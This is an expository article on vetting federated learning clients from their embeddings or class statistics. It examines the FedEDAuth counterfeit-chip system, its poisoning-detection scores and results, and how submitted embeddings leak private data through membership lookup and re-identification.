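# Vetting federated learning clients by their embeddings and data summaries: what the submissions reveal about private data

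## Federated learning, embeddings and the kinds of leakage

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Google uses it to improve next-word suggestions on phone keyboards, and hospitals can use it to train a shared diagnostic model while each keeps its own patient records. The parties are called clients, and a central server combines the results of their training.

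In federated learning, a client's data never reaches the server, so the server cannot inspect it for quality. Some systems therefore ask each client for a description of its data first, and admit only the clients whose descriptions look normal. But these descriptions reveal information about private data, so the design has to balance how much they reveal against how much checking is still possible when clients reveal less.

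### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model $w_t$, which is just a long list of numbers (the model's parameters). Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own data for a few passes, arrives at a slightly different model $w_{t+1}^k$, and sends it back. The server then takes an average, weighted by how much data each client has:

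$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over the clients taking part. A client with 300 images has three times the weight of a client with 100. The server sends out the result as the starting model for the next round.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) divides the same loop into broadcast, client computation, aggregation and model update. The server does not access training examples at any step, and it cannot verify even $n_k$.

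The updates a client sends can still reveal something about its data. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple word-count model, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a person typed. An update can never carry more information than the raw data and usually carries much less, but how much less varies.

Data differs between honest clients because each phone or hospital has its own users, habits and equipment. Such data is usually called non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"). These differences make vetting harder, since a client whose data looks strange may be an attacker or just a clinic with an old scanner.

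### Poisoning, and what vetting tests

Poisoning means altering training data or model updates to damage or steer the shared model. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training set and then trains as usual. The simplest version is label flipping, such as labeling counterfeit parts as genuine. A backdoor is subtler. The attacker adds a small trigger, such as a faint scratch, to some training images, so that the finished model behaves normally except on inputs containing the trigger. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes this as a stronger attack because the update need not correspond to any ordinary local training.

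Both kinds exploit the average, which takes in whatever arrives. A client that trains faithfully on dirty data follows every rule of the protocol.

The practical danger of poisoning is less clear than the volume of research on it suggests. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites evidence that mislabelled data can do very little harm, because the honest clients' updates dilute it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that idealised experiments often overstate the risk. For instance, many attacks assume that the same group of attackers takes part in every round. If the server instead draws 10 clients at random from 100, an attacker would have to control about 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of holding at least 4 of the 10. However, only three of the fourteen platforms they surveyed list any built-in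 defence against poisoning. Random selection also helps mainly with large populations of phones. When a few dozen organisations all take part in every round, a bad client's update is always included in the average.

Vetting means trying to decide, before combining a client's update with the others, whether the client's data looks acceptable. Some papers call this authentication, including *FedEDAuth* (Lodge, Aklekar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting counterfeit computer chips that admits clients based on their full set of embeddings. The term is confusing because authentication usually means establishing who a client is, as a password or certificate does, whatever data it holds. Vetting measures how far a submission lies from what clean data looks like, so it would pass an unknown client with normal data and could reject a well-known hospital with unusual patients.

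It also tests only the data the client chose to describe. A summary does not ensure that the client trains on that same data, and a model poisoner does not need dirty data.

### Encoders and embeddings

To let the server compare clients' data without receiving the raw images, each client first runs its data through an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of $d$ numbers called the input's embedding. Embeddings are also easier to compare meaningfully than pixel values, which are a poor guide to what an image shows. A well-trained encoder places similar inputs close together, so photographs of worn chips land in one region and photographs of new ones in another.

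In the systems considered here, the encoder is shared (every client uses the same copy) and frozen (nobody trains it further). Sharing ensures that the 200th number in one client's embedding measures the same thing as the 200th number in another's. Because the encoder is frozen, if a client's embeddings are unusual, the cause is the data rather than drift in the encoder. The encoder need not be related to the model being trained. Lodge and colleagues have clients compute embeddings with a fixed vision transformer, while the model they train together is a different, smaller network.

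The arrangement creates a privacy risk. Anyone with the encoder, including the server that distributes it, can embed any candidate image and get the same numbers the client would, up to rounding.

### What a client can submit

Lodge and colleagues divide 70% of their 6,387 chip images among 50 clients for training, which gives each client about 89 images. For illustration, this section assumes a client with 89 images, about 45 each of authentic and counterfeit chips, and embeddings of 768 numbers, a common size for vision transformers.

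Short of sending the images themselves, such a client can submit at most every embedding with its label. The embeddings contain 89 × 768 = 68,352 numbers.

*Parametric Feature Transfer* (Beitollahi, Bie and colleagues, 2024) has each client describe each class as a mixture of $K$ Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds and send only the weight, centre and spread of each cloud. If each cloud has its own spread along every axis but no tilt, a class requires $(2d+1)K$ numbers. With ten clouds per class, the example client would send 30,740 numbers. How much a mixture hides depends heavily on $K$. With 45 images and ten clouds, a typical cloud summarises four or five images, and with 45 clouds each centre could be the embedding of a single image.

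With one cloud per class, the submission comes down to a mean and a covariance (the covariance records how the embeddings spread and which dimensions vary together). Clients need not send these directly. Turazza, Picone and Mamei (2026), in *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family*, have them send, for each class $c$, the count $N_c$, the sum of the embeddings $A_c = \sum x_i$, and the sum of products $S_c = \sum x_i x_i^\top$. The rest is arithmetic:

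$$\mu_c = \frac{A_c}{N_c}, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{S_c - A_c A_c^\top / N_c}{N_c - 1}$$

For the example client, the two means and two full covariances contain 592,128 numbers, nearly nine times as many as the embeddings they summarize. They also reveal a lot about the data. Once the mean is subtracted, 45 embeddings span a subspace of at most 44 of the 768 dimensions, and the covariance identifies that subspace. A server could embed a candidate image, subtract the mean, and check whether the result lies in the subspace, which would almost never happen with an unrelated image.

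Sending only the mean embedding of each class, also called a prototype, avoids this and takes just 1,536 numbers for two classes. *Covariances for Free* (Goswami, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) uses means partly for privacy, on the grounds that covariances expose a client's feature distribution when all clients share one frozen encoder. Withholding covariances protects the spread of each client's own data, but the server can still estimate a class's covariance over all clients from how their means scatter around the overall mean, provided that the clients' data come from the same distribution. This estimate is the paper's main result.

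A client might send only its class counts, such as 45 examples of one class and 44 of another. Or it might only add to a sum, so that the server can't read its contribution separately. *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (2025) builds a classifier from such sums. With secure aggregation, a type of protocol that shows the server the sum but not the individual contributions, the server learns only the sums.

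| What the client submits | Numbers, for the example client |
|---|---|
| Every embedding, with labels | 68,352 |
| Mixture, ten untilted clouds per class | 30,740 |
| Mean and full covariance per class | 592,128 |
| Means only | 1,536 |
| Counts only | 2 |
| Contribution to a sum | none that the server can trace to this client |

The rows are ordered roughly from most to least revealing, though the third row shows that the size of a submission is a poor measure of what it reveals. Vetting is difficult in the last case because a server that sees only a total cannot identify which client spoiled it.

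### Four kinds of leakage

Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) define the main privacy attacks as games in which an adversary sees a trained model and guesses something about its training data. The same definitions work if the adversary sees a client's submission instead of a model.

Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record is in the dataset. If a clinic's dataset contains only patients with some infectious disease, anyone who learns that a person's record is in it also learns that the person was infected.

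In attribute inference, an attacker deduces a hidden characteristic of a particular record or person. For example, an attacker might infer a patient's sex from the embedding of a chest scan that the clinic submitted for another purpose. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *A Survey of What to Share in Federated Learning*, which is to collect other samples for which the characteristic is known and train a small network to predict it from the embedding.

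Property inference means learning facts about a dataset as a whole, such as its proportion of women or its mix of labels. A chip distributor, for example, may not want competitors to know what fraction of its images show counterfeits, but its counts of counterfeit and genuine images reveal this without any attack. Vetting is a property inference to which the client has agreed, since the server uses the submission to infer whether the dataset looks clean. The same submission tends to reveal other properties of the dataset too.

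Reconstruction rebuilds an input, or something close to it. Beitollahi and colleagues trained a generative model on pairs of embeddings and images, then gave it embeddings of images outside its training set. The model produced recognisable versions of the original small photographs.

Salem and colleagues prove that protecting against one of these attacks does not always protect against another, so anyone proposing a defence has to name the attack it is meant to stop.

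This section concerns whether a person's data was in the client's dataset, but an attacker may also try to find out whether it was in the encoder's own training data. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, tested this second kind of attack on encoders for heart recordings. In two of the five cohorts, and for two of the four encoder types, an attacker who could see embeddings identified every tested participant at a nominal 1% false positive rate. The non-participants came from other datasets, so the attack may have partly detected differences between recording devices. That leak comes from what an encoder retains of its pretraining. Membership in the client's dataset, which the encoder may never have seen, leaks through the submission and would do so even if the encoder had memorised nothing.

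### Scoring an attack

A membership attack usually gives each candidate record a score, and the attacker labels those above some threshold as members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real members that the attack catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

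AUC averages an attack's performance over everyone, and Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that privacy should not be measured by averages. An attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of about 0.5005 (they round it to 51%), yet it seriously harms the people it exposes. Conversely, one simple attack they tested was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of members and non-members, but caught no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, and researchers still judge attacks this way, as *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) shows.

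A common choice is the TPR at 1% FPR, but even a 1% FPR can produce many false positives. Suppose a curious server tests 10,000 images against the example client, including all 89 of the client's images. At 1% FPR, it wrongly labels about 99 of the other images as members. Even if the attack identifies all 89 members, more than half of the images it labels as members are not.

Membership advantage is TPR minus FPR, which is 0 when the attacker does no better than guessing and 1 when it is always right. Salem and colleagues derive it from a more general formula for the attacker's gain over a baseline guess. If members and non-members are equally likely, the attacker is right with probability $p = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TPR} + \tfrac12(1-\mathrm{FPR})$, and the advantage $2p - 1$ equals TPR − FPR. An advantage measured at 1% FPR cannot exceed 0.99.

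### Local differential privacy

These metrics describe the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy limits all possible attacks at once, by adding noise. In the local version the client adds the noise before sending anything, so the protection holds against the server as well. Let $M$ be the noisy procedure that turns a dataset into a submission. It satisfies the definition with parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible submissions,

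$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Replacing one record with another can change the probability of anything the server might see by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. Many systems use a weaker form that adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side. $\delta$ should be far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, because a client that published one of its records at random would satisfy the weaker form with $\delta = 1/n$.

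If $S$ is the set of submissions that lead an attacker to say "member", the inequality means that TPR is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times FPR. At 1% FPR and $\varepsilon = 1$, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of members. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the definition permits a TPR above 99%, which is practically no protection.

Much of the literature on local differential privacy assumes that each person holds a single record, so the guarantee covers everything the person sends. The example client holds 89 images, so the guarantee covers each image separately and doesn't give the same protection to facts that depend on all of them, such as the label mix. The amount of noise a client needs depends on how much one record can change the submission.

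### Who is watching

Unless a particular system changes the assumption, the observer here is the server. It follows the protocol, so it does not send out a doctored encoder or tamper with messages, but its operators study everything that arrives. Shao and colleagues call this a passive attack by a semi-honest party. The server has the encoder, a reference set of trusted clean data, any public data it downloads, and each client's submission with the client's name attached, except where secure aggregation hides individual submissions. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that potential attackers in federated learning are mainly insiders, meaning the server and the other clients, so outsiders matter less here.

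This assumption is stricter than in some designs. Lodge and colleagues also treat their central server as semi-honest, but they send the embeddings to a second, trusted server under an independent authority.

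## FedEDAuth: admitting clients by their full set of embeddings

SparkFun, which sells electronic parts to hobbyists, once found that it had bought a batch of fake microcontrollers. According to Reza and Crandall in *IC-ChipNet*, someone had apparently taken cheap discarded chips, removed the markings, and relabelled them as a much more expensive part. A model that spots such fakes from photographs needs many examples, and the firms that hold the examples compete with each other. Federated learning clearly suits this situation, but Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, note that hardware companies tend to avoid even an indirect risk of exposing their designs. Any vetting scheme therefore needs a good reason to require more data from them.

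FedEDAuth, which Lodge and colleagues published in May 2026, requires each client to submit the embedding and label of every training image it holds. Several of these researchers had previously found that five bad clients out of fifty could lower the accuracy of a shared chip model, even when the server used aggregation rules designed to resist poisoning. FedEDAuth is meant to remove such clients before they contribute anything.

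### Two servers and a fixed encoder

The system has three parties. The clients are supply-chain companies such as contract manufacturers, distributors and testing facilities. A central server runs the training and averages the clients' updates. A separate authentication server decides which clients may take part. An independent auditing body is meant to run this server, much as outside laboratories already certify parts. The server also holds the reference set, a "golden" collection of images that the auditing body trusts.

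In each round, the authentication server sends every client the same frozen vision transformer. Each client runs its images through the model and returns the full list of pairs $(x_j, y_j)$, where $x_j$ is an embedding and $y_j$ is its label. The authentication server scores the list against the reference set and issues a verification tag to each client that passes. Only clients with a tag train the counterfeit detector, a small image classifier called ResNet-18, for 50 passes over their own data. They send the resulting model updates to the central server, which never receives the embeddings.

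### Three scores and a weighted sum

The authentication server first embeds its own reference images. For each class $c$, it computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the embeddings and sets a cut-off distance $\tau_c$ so that, say, 99% of the clean reference embeddings lie within it.

The outlier fraction $F_i$ is the share of a client's embeddings that fall beyond the cut-off. Distance here is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction:

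$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(x-\mu_c)}, \qquad F_i = \frac{\text{number of embeddings with } d(x) > \tau_c}{\text{number of embeddings}}$$

The mean shift $M_i$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the client's class mean $\hat\mu_c^{(i)}$ and the reference mean, averaged over the set of classes $\mathcal{C}$:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left\lVert \hat\mu_c^{(i)} - \mu_c \right\rVert$$

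For the micro-cluster score $C_i$, the server pools the client's embeddings of a class with the reference embeddings of that class and uses k-means to split the pool into two clusters. K-means looks for cluster centres that keep the total squared distance from points to their nearest centre small. A cluster counts as suspicious if most of its points come from the client, it is compact, and its centre lies far from the clean data. Lodge and colleagues describe $C_i$ as the strength of such clusters but give no formula for it.

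The suspicion score combines all three:

$$S_i = w_C C_i + w_M M_i + w_F F_i^{\,p}$$

The operator chooses the weights and the exponent $p$. The outlier fraction had the largest weight in the chip experiments, but the paper omits the values, so readers cannot recompute the published scores from it.

A toy example with two-number embeddings shows how $F_i$ and $M_i$ are calculated. Suppose the reference images of authentic chips centre on (2, 1), with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, and let $\tau = 3$. A client has four authentic chips at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), plus four counterfeits that include no outliers and whose mean matches their reference mean. The points (1, 1) and (3, 1) are at distance 1. The other two are at $\sqrt{1/1 + 4/0.25} \approx 4.1$, so they are outliers, and $F_i = 2/8 = 0.25$. The client's authentic mean is (2, 2), one unit from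 the reference mean, so $M_i = (1+0)/2 = 0.5$.

The cluster score probably wouldn't catch the two stray points when the pool contains 100 reference embeddings with a bell-shaped distribution. Splitting the whole pool into a left half and a right half reduces the total squared distance by about 67, while separating the two strays reduces it by only about 8. K-means therefore tends to split the healthy embeddings down the middle, and $C_i = 0$. With illustrative values $w_F = 4$, $w_M = w_C = 1$ and $p = 2$, the client scores $4 \times 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.75$. An honest client with $F_i = 0.01$ and $M_i = 0.2$ would score about 0.2, and a thoroughly poisoned one with $F_i = 1$, $M_i = 2$ and $C_i = 1$ would score 7.

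Two-way clustering had a better justification in an older setting. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, applied it to the internal activations of a network that had already trained on the poisoned data. In one of their tests, stop signs with a sticker on them were labelled "speed limit". The trained network gives such an image the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but it does so because it responds to the stop sign and the sticker together. K-means put poisoned and clean images in different clusters more than 99% of the time. Since k-means returns two clusters even when there is no poison, Chen and colleagues added further tests, such as whether one cluster is much smaller than the other. FedEDAuth's encoder, however, has never trained on the trigger, so poisoned embeddings form a separate group only if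 the trigger happens to change something the encoder already represents. Even in the original setting, two clusters separate conspicuous triggers well but subtle ones badly, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021).

The outlier fraction also has a problem, because computing it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$. For embeddings of 768 numbers, that inverse doesn't exist unless the server has at least 769 reference images of the class. Lodge and colleagues say the reference set need not be large, but give no size. With 1,000 images per class the inverse exists but is overfitted, so the distances for new clean images would be, on average, about twice those for the images used to estimate it. If the server set $\tau_c$ on the same 1,000 images, nearly every honest client would have a very high outlier fraction.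 Standard fixes include shrinking the covariance towards a simpler form, compressing the embeddings, and setting the cut-off on separate clean images. Given the results below, they presumably used something of the kind.

Mahalanobis distance also works best when the embeddings in each class form a bell-shaped cloud, which real embeddings don't quite do. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that the length of the embedding vector strongly confounds the distance, so an image can get a misleading score because its embedding is unusually long or short. The paper proposes normalising the embeddings before computing the distance, which FedEDAuth could easily adopt.

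### Five scratched clients among fifty

The 6,387 chip images come from Reza and Crandall, who gathered them from eBay, Amazon and other websites and labelled each with one of 27 manufacturers. They did not label any counterfeits, because photographs of known counterfeits are scarce. Lodge and colleagues made their own by altering 3,000 of the images with overlays of scratches, smudges, fingerprints and fading, and with changes to lighting and noise. They treated the remaining 3,387 as authentic. The classifier therefore learns to recognise simulated wear on photographs from the web, some of which may already show counterfeits.

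Fifty clients received random, uneven shares of the training images, and five of those clients were poisoned. The five held 4.46% of the data, or roughly 200 training images. That is about 40 each, compared with about 95 for an average honest client. Every image on a poisoned client, whatever its label, received one of five faint scratch patterns.

In every trial the five poisoned clients were the five most suspicious, with outlier fractions near 1.0, and no honest client triggered a false alarm. A random ranking would put those five on top about once in two million tries, so luck can't explain the result. The false alarm rate is less certain, because zero alarms among 45 honest clients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The paper leaves an analysis over many random seeds to future work.

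It is also unclear what the scores detected. Scratches are among the marks that define a counterfeit in this dataset, so an authentic chip with an added scratch is effectively a mislabelled counterfeit and should look wrong under the label "authentic". But a scratched counterfeit should look ordinary if the reference set contains counterfeits made in the same way, and outlier fractions near 1.0 mean that nearly all of the scratched counterfeits were outliers too. Perhaps the encoder embeds the trigger scratches differently from the counterfeit ones, or embeds one overlay on top of another differently, or perhaps the reference set had few scratched chips. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The difference matters because authentic chips get scratched in handling, and an honest distributor that handles chips carelessly might score like an attacker.

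In a further test, Lodge and colleagues poisoned only 90%, 70% or 50% of the images on each bad client. At 50%, one of the five began to overlap with the clean group. This is a bit surprising, because if full poisoning gives an outlier fraction near 1, half poisoning should give about 0.5, still far above the 0.01 that the 99% cut-off implies for clean data. The exponent may explain the overlap, since with $p = 4$ a fraction of 0.5 contributes only 0.06. Honest clients may also have many more outliers than 1%. Lodge and colleagues attribute the overlap to a weaker poisoning signal, and add that averaging dilutes such light poisoning anyway.

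That may be right for overall accuracy, where even full poisoning did little:

| Aggregation method | Accuracy, clean clients | Accuracy, five poisoned clients |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 94.47% | 93.01% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 93.33% | 92.18% |
| Krum (picks the update closest to its neighbours) | 83.42% | 78.73% |
| FedEDAuth filter before training | not reported | 94.17% |

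The test set is 15% of the images, or about 958. So the attack on federated averaging costs about 14 correct answers, and the filter wins back about 11 of them. The last three might simply reflect having five fewer clients to learn from. An accuracy near 94% on this many images has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and the filter's gain is 1.16. Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than that suggests, but without repeated runs it is hard to be confident that the gain is real. (Krum does far more damage than the attack. Federated averaging with five poisoned clients beats Krum with none by almost ten points.)

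Accuracy may be the wrong measure here, because the attacker's stated aim is to get counterfeits accepted as authentic, and a successful backdoor doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary images. The paper doesn't report how often a scratched counterfeit passes as genuine, with or without the filter. So the evidence that FedEDAuth finds heavily poisoned clients is much stronger than the evidence that filtering them out protects the model.

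### Unusual honest clients and informed attackers

The authors divided one pool of images at random, so their honest clients all resembled each other. This problem is common in such experiments because most standard datasets were not designed for federated learning, as *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* points out. Researchers have to invent a way of splitting them, and the split determines how similar the clients are.

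Real chip companies would differ much more. Lee and colleagues describe hardware data as highly specialised, with little overlap between firms, and different manufacturing processes add further variation. Reza and Crandall found in their experiments that embeddings of chip photographs group by manufacturer to a considerable extent. The embeddings of an honest distributor that stocks chips from a single maker could therefore meet all the conditions for a suspicious cluster by forming a compact group, made up mostly of its own points, some way from the overall mean.

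Lodge and colleagues acknowledge that non-IID clients could narrow the gap between honest and poisoned scores, and they plan to work on adaptive thresholds. But if a specialised honest client scores higher than a half-poisoned one, any threshold will misclassify at least one of them. A more varied reference set would help the honest distributor, but it would also enlarge the clean region in which a poisoner could hide.

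Small honest clients face a similar problem because they will tend to have larger mean shifts. A mean over five images is about three times as noisy as a mean over 45. In the experiment, the poisoned clients happened to be less than half the size of the honest ones. This must have made them slightly easier to find, but it can't account for outlier fractions near 1.

The FedEDAuth paper also lists three untested attacks: label flipping, model poisoning, and triggers designed with the embeddings in mind. Whether the embeddings reveal label flipping depends on the encoder. If it places authentic and counterfeit chips far apart, flipped labels produce outliers, but if it barely separates them, the embeddings of a flipped dataset look normal under either label.

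The authentication server gives clients the encoder, so an attacker who knows about the check can test triggers on its own machine and keep one that hardly changes the embeddings. It doesn't know the reference mean or the cut-off, but it can make a reasonable estimate of both from its own clean images. It can also submit embeddings of the unscratched originals and train on the scratched versions, which only some proof linking the embedded images to the training images could prevent.

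### How limited is "very limited information"?

Lodge and colleagues write that embeddings "inherently reveal very limited information about the underlying data". They did not test this claim with a privacy attack, but existing results on the same image collection are relevant to it.

Reza and Crandall used embeddings from AlexNet, an old network trained on general photographs, to guess who made each chip. For every test image, they found the nearest training embeddings and took a majority vote over their manufacturers. This was right for 60.08% of test images, compared with about 10% for always guessing the most common manufacturer. When they trained a better network specifically for chips, accuracy rose to 83.69%. FedEDAuth uses a different encoder, so these exact figures don't carry over, but that encoder is a modern vision transformer chosen for the quality of its embeddings, which are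 unlikely to reveal much less about the manufacturer than AlexNet's did.

The authentication server could run the same attack with its reference images, whose manufacturers it can identify from the logos. It would learn roughly whose chips each distributor stocks. The labels also reveal what share is marked as counterfeit. With the list, the server can look up particular images and perhaps reconstruct others.

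How much this matters depends on the data. Photographs of the outside of a chip are less sensitive than the electron-microscope images that Lee and colleagues worked with, where the circuit layout is the trade secret. But Lodge and colleagues present FedEDAuth as a general layer for any federated system, with a replaceable encoder, and a hospital's scans would be more sensitive than photographs of chips.

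In practice the protection comes from isolating the authentication server. The central server receives the model updates, but from vetting it receives only a pass or fail result for each client. This helps as long as the two servers don't share what they have. Some organisation still has to choose the encoder, maintain the reference set and repair the authentication server, although the paper describes that server as autonomous and outside the control of the clients, the central server and any human. That organisation could read the embeddings. The embeddings can also leak by accident. The threat model of *TrustCLIP* (2026), a method for making image features harder to turn back into pictures, includes embeddings that escape through a failure of shared storage.

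The argument from trust is awkward because clients who trusted the authority completely could send it the images, and an expert's inspection of those would be far better than any of these scores. Sending embeddings instead only makes sense if the authority might be curious or might be hacked, and in that case somebody needs to have measured what the embeddings reveal.

### What each score needs

Most of the scores don't need the full list of embeddings. Mean shift uses only the class means, and it may well have been enough for the main experiment. If a trigger moves each embedding by a vector $v$, and a share $q$ of the class carries the trigger, the class mean moves by $q\lVert v\rVert$. With every image poisoned, $q = 1$ and the mean moves the full distance, unless different triggers shift the embeddings in different directions and partly cancel. The poisoned clients did have clearly elevated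 mean distances, but there are no results for each score on its own, so we can only guess whether the means alone would have found all five. The means would do worse against a client with a few strongly altered images, since a small $q$ makes the shift hard to tell from ordinary variation between clients.

The client could compute its own outlier fraction. The server would send out $\mu_c$, $\Sigma_c$ and $\tau_c$, and the client would reply with a single number, such as 0.02. This reveals very little about the client's data, but it relies on the client to tell the truth and shows an attacker exactly where the boundary lies. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) argues against self-reporting partly because clients may lack a complete or consistent view of their own data, and has the server test each client's uploaded model instead.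 That objection is weaker here because every client would measure against the same reference. Lying is the bigger problem, but sending the full set of embeddings doesn't stop a determined liar either, since the client computes those too. A self-computed score would still work for a client that doesn't know its data is bad.

Between these options, a client could send its class means and covariances. Write $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ for the client's mean and covariance in class $c$ (dividing by $n$, the number of images). Then the server can work out the average squared distance exactly:

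$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} d(x_j)^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_c^{-1}\hat\Sigma\right) + (\hat\mu-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(\hat\mu-\mu_c)$$

For the authentic chips in the toy case, this gives 5 + 4 = 9, compared with about 2 for clean data. The server can detect that something is wrong, but not whether half the images are far out or all of them are moderately far out. Sending full covariances also reveals a great deal, as the previous section showed.

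FedEDAuth computes its cluster score from individual points, but in principle the server could do without them. *Differentially Private Federated k-Means Clustering with Server-Side Data* (2025) uses the fact that each step of k-means depends only on sums and counts. The server announces the current centres, and each client assigns each of its points to the nearest one, then returns the number of points and their sum for each cluster. In that system the server receives only noisy totals over all clients. FedEDAuth would need each client's figures separately, and these can reveal individual embeddings. If a single point changes cluster between two steps, subtracting one of a cluster's sums from the next gives that point's embedding exactly. FedEDAuth would also have to rely on clients to assign their points honestly.

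| Score | Least the server could receive | Numbers, for the example client with 89 images |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Class means | 1,536 |
| Outlier fraction | The fraction itself, from an honest client | 1 |
| Micro-cluster score, as designed | Every embedding, with labels | 68,352 |

The score that needs the most data is therefore also the one with the weakest case for it. Waffle, the system most similar to FedEDAuth, needs much less. *Wavelet Scattering Transform and Fourier Representation for Offline Detection of Malicious Clients* (Licciardi, Leo and Carbone, 2026) describes how each Waffle client sends one short vector before training starts. The client finds the main patterns of variation in its images, adds them together weighted by importance, and passes the result through a fixed set of filters that record texture at several scales. The server classifies the vector using a model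 it has trained on public images by simulating clean clients and clients with blurred or noisy data.

Waffle did well on standard datasets of small images. Even when 90% of the clients were malicious, the wavelet version flagged no honest ones. It also worked against an attack that blanked out half of each image in random blocks. On a text task it again flagged no honest clients, but its F1 score of 0.73 implies that it missed about four in ten of the malicious ones. These attacks are easier to detect from a single vector because noise or blur on all of a client's images changes their overall texture. A small backdoor trigger on a few images might barely alter the vector, and Licciardi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

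## What a list of embeddings gives away

Anyone who has both the encoder and a client's list of embeddings can test guesses about the client's images, and can train other networks to recover information about the images from the list, even though the embeddings look like meaningless numbers. Encryption would protect the images with a key that the reader lacks, but in FedEDAuth the authentication server itself hands out the encoder.

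### Looking up a known image

Suppose the server has an image $a$ and wants to know whether a client holds it. It runs $a$ through the shared encoder $f$, measures the distance from the result to every submitted embedding $x_j$, and answers "yes" if

$$\min_j \lVert f(a) - x_j \rVert < t$$

for some small tolerance $t$. If the client does hold the image, the smallest distance is zero apart from rounding, because the client ran the same file through the same network. If it doesn't, the nearest embedding belongs to some other picture and lies much further away. Checking 10,000 candidates against the example client's 89 embeddings takes 890,000 distance calculations, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

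This is membership inference with almost none of the usual uncertainty. The lookup should find all 89 of the client's images and flag no others, except any copies of those images. Its membership advantage is therefore close to 1.

Membership inference is harder for attackers who see only a trained model, because they must work out whether a record was in the training data from the traces it left in the model. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on frozen embeddings of chest X-rays and attacked the classifiers. With one encoder, the attack reached an AUC of 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger one trained for 30 passes. *FedDyMem* (2025), a paper on federated detection of defective products, reports an AUC of only 0.6024 for a server that tries to infer whether a client holds a particular image from ordinary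 federated averaging.

Rounding the embeddings more coarsely wouldn't help much. Even if the client kept only the sign of each number, every image would still have a pattern of 768 pluses and minuses, which is plenty to tell 89 images apart.

When the server recognises a picture it already has, the match reveals who else has the picture and, because each embedding arrives with a label, how they labelled it. A chip maker that supplied photographs of its own products could find out which distributors had them and whether those distributors had labelled them as counterfeit. In a hospital system, the label might be a diagnosis.

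### Copies, preprocessing and similar pictures

Duplicates make a match less informative. If ten distributors all downloaded the same catalogue photograph of a chip, a match shows that a client has the file, but not that it ever had the chip. Medical scans are rarely shared this way, so a match on a scan is more informative.

The attacker also has to prepare the image as the client did. Cropping, resizing and compression all change the embedding a little, so if the attacker gets them wrong, the distance is no longer zero. This is a weak defence in a vetting system, because the server needs every client to prepare images the same way to keep honest clients' embeddings close to the reference set. Even if the preparation steps are secret, an attacker could try a few dozen common combinations, and an exact match on any image would reveal the right combination.

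A more serious obstacle is that the attacker may not have the client's image, only another picture of the same person or object. With medical images, this protects the client less than one might hope. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays showed the same person, and it reached an AUC of 0.9940. They trained that network specifically to recognise people, whereas a vetting system would use a general encoder.

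Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, tested five frozen general encoders, none trained to identify anyone. They embedded brain scans from two collections in which every patient had returned for further scans. For each scan, they found the most similar embedding among all the others and checked whether it came from the same patient.

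| Encoder | OASIS-2 (150 patients) | MIRIAD (69 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AnatCL, trained on brain scans | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| DINO-ViT, trained on everyday photographs | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| SAM-Med3D, trained to outline organs | 13.9% | 77.5% |
| Random guess | 0.7% | 1.5% |

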